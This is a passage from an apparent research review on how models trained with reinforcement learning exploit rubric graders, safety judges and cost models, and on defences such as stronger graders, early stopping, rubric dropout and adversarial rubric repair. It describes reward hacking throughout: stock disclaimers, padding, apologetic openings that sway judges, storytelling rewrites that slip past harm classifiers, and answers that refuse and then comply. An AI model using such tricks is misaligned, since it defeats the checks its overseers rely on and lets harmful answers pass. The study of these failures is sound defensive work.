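Liao and colleagues call a verdict on a set of rules inconsistent if it differs from what the verdicts on the individual rules imply, since breaking any rule breaks the whole set. Inconsistent verdicts rose from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of that increase could be accumulated noise. If a judge wrongly reported a violation 1% of the time when it saw a rule alone, checking all 57 separately would produce at least one false report in 44% of conversations that broke no rules.

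Noise of that kind doesn't explain the results for individual rules. Depending on the model, between 65% and 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and nearly all the shifts were towards leniency. Many of the largest shifts involved rules about style, such as being concise, where leniency does little harm. But all six models became less likely to report violations of a rule against pursuing goals other than those the chatbot was given. There are no correct answers to check against, so the stricter verdicts on single rules may sometimes be wrong.

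Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict made three of the models more consistent and two less consistent. Training a judge for consistency and automatically rewriting the rules to make their interactions explicit both worked better.

Mu and colleagues avoid the problem by asking about each proposition separately. But an exception written into one rule then doesn't apply to another unless the developers repeat it in that rule's prompt. For example, a rule permitting fiction about self-harm would not affect the grader's verdict on disallowed content unless the prompt for that verdict included it.

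## How models exploit graders, rules and cost models

A safety score can be accurate on ordinary responses and still fail in training, because reinforcement learning keeps producing new responses and favours any that score higher than they should. When the score is based on explicit criteria, the grader may credit a criterion that the response does not meet, for example by treating a vague reassurance as a referral to professional help. A better grader makes this error less common. A response may also meet the criteria and still be bad because they leave out something important, which a better grader cannot fix.

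Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained models to answer medical and science questions, not to refuse harmful requests, so their figures may not carry over to safety training.

### Credit that the response has not earned

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using a weighted rubric for each question. In each subject, they trained it once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked responses to 300 test prompts against the same criteria. The panel had no effect on the reward.

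The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sum covers every criterion for every test prompt, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. $N_k$ is 1 if the grader credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel models mark the response as failing the criterion, and 0 otherwise. If the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

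| Subject | Grader used in training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The starting figure of 39% probably overstates the problem. A grader that makes random mistakes will credit some unmet criteria for the first time at every check, even if the model hasn't changed, so errors are more common among new credits than among all credits. The rise is better evidence, although some of it could come from the model running out of real improvements, which would leave false credits as a larger share of the total. In medicine, however, the weak grader's scores kept rising while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then fell to 0.36.

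The results split similarly on HealthBench, the set of clinical conversations with physician-written criteria. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 21.4% to 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%, while the one trained with the strong grader finished at 31.6%.

Larger models had the same problem. In models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak medical grader again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

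A model can exploit a grader more than the grader's accuracy before training suggests. On the original model's responses, the weak grader wrongly credited two to four times as many criteria as the strong one. During training, it gave about seven times as many false credits, though the two comparisons measured error slightly differently.

The panel can also be wrong. The strong grader matched about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels from medical experts roughly as well as the panel members did, so some of the 15–21% of new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct.

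### Three kinds of grader error

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 false credits by cause. The examples in the table are invented and apply the same errors to safety propositions.

| Grader error | Share of false credits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credits a criterion with several parts when only some are met | 36.0% | The rule asks for an apology and an acknowledgement of the user's feelings, and the reply only apologises |
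| Treats something implied as if the response had stated it | 34.6% | The rule asks for a referral to a professional, and the reply says "you don't have to face this alone" |
| Accepts something related but different | 29.4% | The rule asks for a referral to a professional, and the reply suggests ringing a friend |

The proportions were nearly the same for both graders, in both subjects and throughout training. The model found more errors of each kind as training went on, but no new kinds. Developers could therefore look for likely exploits by studying a grader's mistakes before training.

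Splitting criteria with several parts into single questions should reduce the errors graders make on them. Graders made these errors even though the grading prompt said that a response must meet every part. Splitting would help less with the other two kinds of error. Grading the criteria together or separately also seems to make little difference. When Mahmoud and colleagues had the graders judge each medical criterion in its own request, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

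### Meeting the criteria with a worse answer

Training with the strong grader did not ensure better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-judge panel compare the resulting medical model with the original on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it.

Without the rubric, they also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

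| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges' instructions may have widened the gap. The judges had to pay special attention to factual errors and score a response listing many items with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate one. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it also penalizes the trained model's main weakness.

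Judging without a rubric can be unreliable too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which found a similar reversal in medicine, reports that one judge preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of science comparisons and another in 90.3%. On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. The three judges in the medical study agreed more closely, each preferring the original model on 68% to 73% of prompts.

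Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what the rubrics reward. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or clear language, held 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that forbid something or check whether claims are true. It is much harder to foresee every way an answer could mislead than to list what a good answer should mention.

Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met in the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more presence criteria and contained more false claims, but these are correlations. The researchers did not test whether a better-balanced rubric would prevent the decline.

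HealthBench offers some support, since its own criteria put only 76.1% of their weight on presence and the same trained model's overall rating fell much less on its prompts, from 4.64 to 4.41. The prompts also differ in other ways, so the criteria may not explain the smaller drop.

Mu and colleagues' safety propositions include many prohibitions, such as those against judging the user or giving disallowed content, so a reward built from them may be less vulnerable to padding than these medical rubrics.

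### Disclaimers and apologies

A typical safety criterion in the medical rubrics requires the response to advise seeing a healthcare provider before taking any action. One stock sentence at the end satisfies it, whatever the rest of the answer recommends. The model learned to add such sentences, and the share of disclaimer criteria it met rose from 25.6% to 60.4% during training. Yet the judges' safety rating of its answers fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61. New factual errors may have outweighed a small benefit from the disclaimers.

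Disclaimer criteria made up 8.4% of the total weight, almost as much as all the prohibitions and correctness checks combined. On average, then, a model could make up for failing nearly all of those checks by adding the right disclaimers.

Shan and Shao describe a cruder version, in which a model repeats the rubric's language, for instance by writing "I have ensured safety". A careful grader should reject this, because the statement is not evidence that the response is safe.

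An apology can mislead a grader even when no rule asks for one. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) reports tests of 11 language models as safety judges, in which apologetic wording alone could shift their preference between two sources of text by up to 98%. Larger judges were not consistently harder to sway. Combining several judges' verdicts helped, but even the best combinations remained sensitive to apologetic wording.

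If a rule-based reward gives points for an apology, and apologetic wording also lowers the grader's estimate of disallowed content, a harmful answer that begins with an apology is rewarded twice. Developers can test for this before training by adding an apology to known harmful answers and checking whether the disallowed-content score changes.

### Does splitting the reward leave less room for hacking?

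Wang and colleagues argue in their 2026 survey that separate criteria, rewards for parts of a response and explicit rubrics distinguish responses that a single score would treat alike, which "systematically narrows the mathematical loopholes". *RubricBench* (2026) similarly argues that yes-or-no checks restrict what a model can exploit.

The argument is plausible, but it is based on a review of methods rather than an experiment that varied the number of criteria. Each new criterion closes one gap but gives the grader another judgment it could get wrong. A criterion that merely asks for more content also strengthens the incentive to write longer answers.

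*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a proof that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some possible true objective that the criteria do not capture at all. The survey uses this result against single scores, but it applies equally to a fixed rubric. The proof does not show that developers are likely to have such an objective.

Mahmoud and colleagues had no single-score reward for comparison, so their findings do not refute the survey's claim. The findings do show that a model can get worse while its score on a detailed rubric improves.

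How much room remains for exploitation depends on the rubric. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics on tasks that have no valid answer. An honest response has to admit this, and a rubric should fail any response that confidently invents an answer. On 45 difficult cases, adversarial answers exploited at least 36% of the rubrics written by each language model tested. They exploited none of the rubrics written to match a list of permitted and forbidden claims for each task.

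The measured exploitation rate also depends on how the checker is set up. With one model's rubrics, attacks and scores held fixed, changing only the checker's set-up gave rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

### Learned scores under optimisation pressure

Learned reward models have the same weakness. In a classic 2023 study, Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that quality rises, peaks and then falls while the training score keeps climbing, a pattern known as reward-model overoptimisation. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same curve for rubrics. The training grader's score for a medical model climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined.

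A reward model's average accuracy may matter less than its accuracy on the best responses. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on how accurate the reward is on high-quality responses, because training pushes the model towards them. Similarly, a cost model could be accurate on obviously harmful answers but fail on the borderline ones that a trained model learns to write.

Constraints can limit overoptimization. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) trained a dialogue model on several reward models at once. Each reward model had a point beyond which a higher score no longer meant better results. The researchers used Lagrange multipliers to keep each score from passing that point.

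Safe RLHF limits cost instead. Once the average cost is within the limit, training pushes the model less to lower it, which should discourage some exploitation of the cost model. However, the helpfulness reward has no ceiling, and a model can also meet the cost limit by exploiting the cost model's errors. Suppose the limit is 0, and rewriting a dangerous answer as a story lowers its cost from 2 to −1. The story counts as safe and keeps its helpfulness reward. It also lowers the average cost, so the multiplier on cost can fall, which reduces the penalty for other dangerous answers.

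No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tracked a model exploiting a Safe RLHF-style cost model during training. The nearest evidence comes from other safety classifiers, many of which also learn from labelled harm. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) describes rewriting model responses in new styles without trying to deceive anyone. In a storytelling style, the share of harmful responses missed rose by 24 percentage points for the HarmBench classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. The change of style had almost no effect on people's judgements. Bullet points made all the classifiers slightly more accurate.

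These tests used fixed responses, but Lee and colleagues used experiments with the commercial judge Jev to study what happens when a model trains against a safety judge. They tracked confidently missed harm, meaning responses to harmful prompts that an outside judge rated unsafe but the training judge confidently passed. The table shows the change between the first 50 training steps and the second half of training.

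| Reward on harmful prompts | Runs | Confidently missed harm, as a share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability of harm | 11 | Fell in every run, significantly in seven |
| Jev's verdict, converted to 0 or 1 | 2 | Rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points |
| WildGuard's probability of harm | 2 | Flat according to one outside judge; rose according to another, in one run from 0.95% to 2.01% |

In the main run with Jev's probabilities, missed harm fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses. Harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so missed harm made up a growing share of the remaining harm. A developer who watched only that share might conclude that the model was learning to evade the judge, even though missed harm was falling.

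Converting the same judge's probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts reversed the result. One likely reason is that 0-or-1 rewards carry less information. In 92% of the groups of eight responses to a harmful prompt, every response received the same reward, so the algorithm had nothing to learn from that group. When the reward was a probability, this happened in 70–75% of groups. The result supports Mu and colleagues' choice to use the grader's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers.

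Standard tests would have missed this problem, because training on yes-or-no verdicts still reduced the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 28.7% to about 16.5%.

With WildGuard, most of the responses that accounted for the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. The main outside judge, Qwen3Guard, labeled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so an outside judge can have the same weakness as the training judge.

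It can also raise false alarms. Two annotators reviewed responses from two of the runs that used Jev's probabilities and judged only 13.3% of the suspected misses harmful, though they often disagreed with each other. No one checked the runs that used yes-or-no verdicts or WildGuard this way, so the evidence for increases in those runs comes only from automatic judges.

### No comparison on equal terms

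No published study seems to compare a proposition-based safety reward with a learned cost model under equal optimisation. Lee and colleagues kept the training procedure fixed, but each of their rewards came from a judge that gives one overall verdict on harm. Shan and Shao note that studies of rubric training are hard to compare directly because they use different base models, benchmarks and algorithms.

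A fair test would start both runs from the same model, with the same prompts and helpfulness reward, and have people or an unrelated judge measure the results. Comparing the models at the same KL divergence from the starting model would be fairer than comparing them after the same number of training steps, because a changing Lagrange multiplier and a fixed weight put different pressure on the safety score.

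### Stronger graders and earlier stopping

Using a stronger grader is the simplest defence against false credit. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, it also reduced the loss of quality that judges saw when rating without the rubric. The drop in overall rating shrank from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, but the original models still won most comparisons.

A stronger grader may also miss what a weaker one misses. In the audit by Lee and colleagues, people labelled ten of Jev's confident passes as harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them.

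Developers can also stop training before exploitation outweighs improvement. A panel of frontier models can show when to stop, but running it at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the model in training. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sample responses $y$ to each question $x$, and compare how likely those responses are with and without the rubric:

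$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\big[\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid x,\text{rubric})\big]$$

Both log-probabilities are averages per token. If they are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.4. As the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

This works because the model already does well when it can read the rubric. In medicine, the panel scored responses written with the rubric at 0.75 before training and between 0.79 and 0.83 afterwards, so they are a fairly steady target. Within each of the four main runs, the gap and the panel's score correlated at 0.91 or higher. With the weak grader, both stopped improving partway through training, while the grader's own score kept rising.

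In the medical runs with the weak grader, stopping when the gap was closest to zero had only a small benefit. It left the panel's score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below its best level, while following the grader's score left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below. Because the gap measures progress towards the rubric, it cannot show important omissions in the rubric itself.

A stronger KL penalty can have a similar effect to stopping training early. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the penalty restored the quality of medical answers only when it was strong enough to keep the model from learning much.

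*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CHERRL, an environment with known biases planted in the reward, so researchers can find the step at which a model starts to exploit them and test whether a detector identifies the exploitation.

### Changing the rubric during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues try to make exploits less reliable with Rubric Dropout, which removes a random part of the rubric from the reward at each training step. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns points only on the steps that include that criterion.

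They used GPT-4o-mini as the grader during training and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the stronger judge. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter model on separate test questions. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Stronger judge's best score | Stronger judge's late score | Late share of criteria wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
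| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

The best scores are similar with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slows the later decline. In science, stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a much better model than training for 600 steps with dropout. The researchers ran each condition only once, and the gains varied with model size. In medicine, dropping half the criteria did not improve the smallest model's late scores, and dropping 60% left the 8-billion-parameter model slightly worse than no dropout.

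Rubrics often state the same requirement in different words. If two criteria reward the same behaviour and ordinary dropout independently removes each one half the time, at least one remains on 75% of steps. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, which cuts that figure to 50%. It outperformed ordinary dropout in both subjects and at every model size.

Safety rules would need an exception from dropout. Dropping the rule against disallowed content on half the steps would leave harmful answers unpenalised on those steps, and the helpful-only score might reward them. A developer could apply the prohibitions at every step and use dropout only for criteria about style or coverage, though no one seems to have tested this.

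### Attacking the reward before training

Another approach is to look for exploits before training starts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use language models to attack and repair each rubric in up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker writes a response that should receive full marks despite a serious fault.
2. The grader confirms the full marks, and a separate judge confirms the fault.
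3. A repair model revises the rubric so that the bad response loses points.
4. A reviewer checks that the revision catches the fault and keeps the other valid criteria.

For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

The repaired rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative. On the safety set, their accuracy was 91.6%, compared with 89.9% for rubrics taken directly from a language model. The average fell to 71.7% when the attacker was asked only to describe possible faults, without writing a response. Having a concrete bad answer seems to make it much easier to tell real gaps from imagined ones.

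Models trained on the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models and five measures. Many of the leads were small, but they held up when the tests adjusted for length and formatting, two common ways of gaining points. The researchers call this only indirect evidence against reward hacking. Unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, they did not measure false credit during training.

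The same idea applies to learned scores. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes training one model to exploit a frozen reward model while an auditor learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. This reduced flattery, padding and cheating on code tests while preserving or improving task performance. The method could in principle also protect a cost model, but none of the three experiments involved harmful requests.
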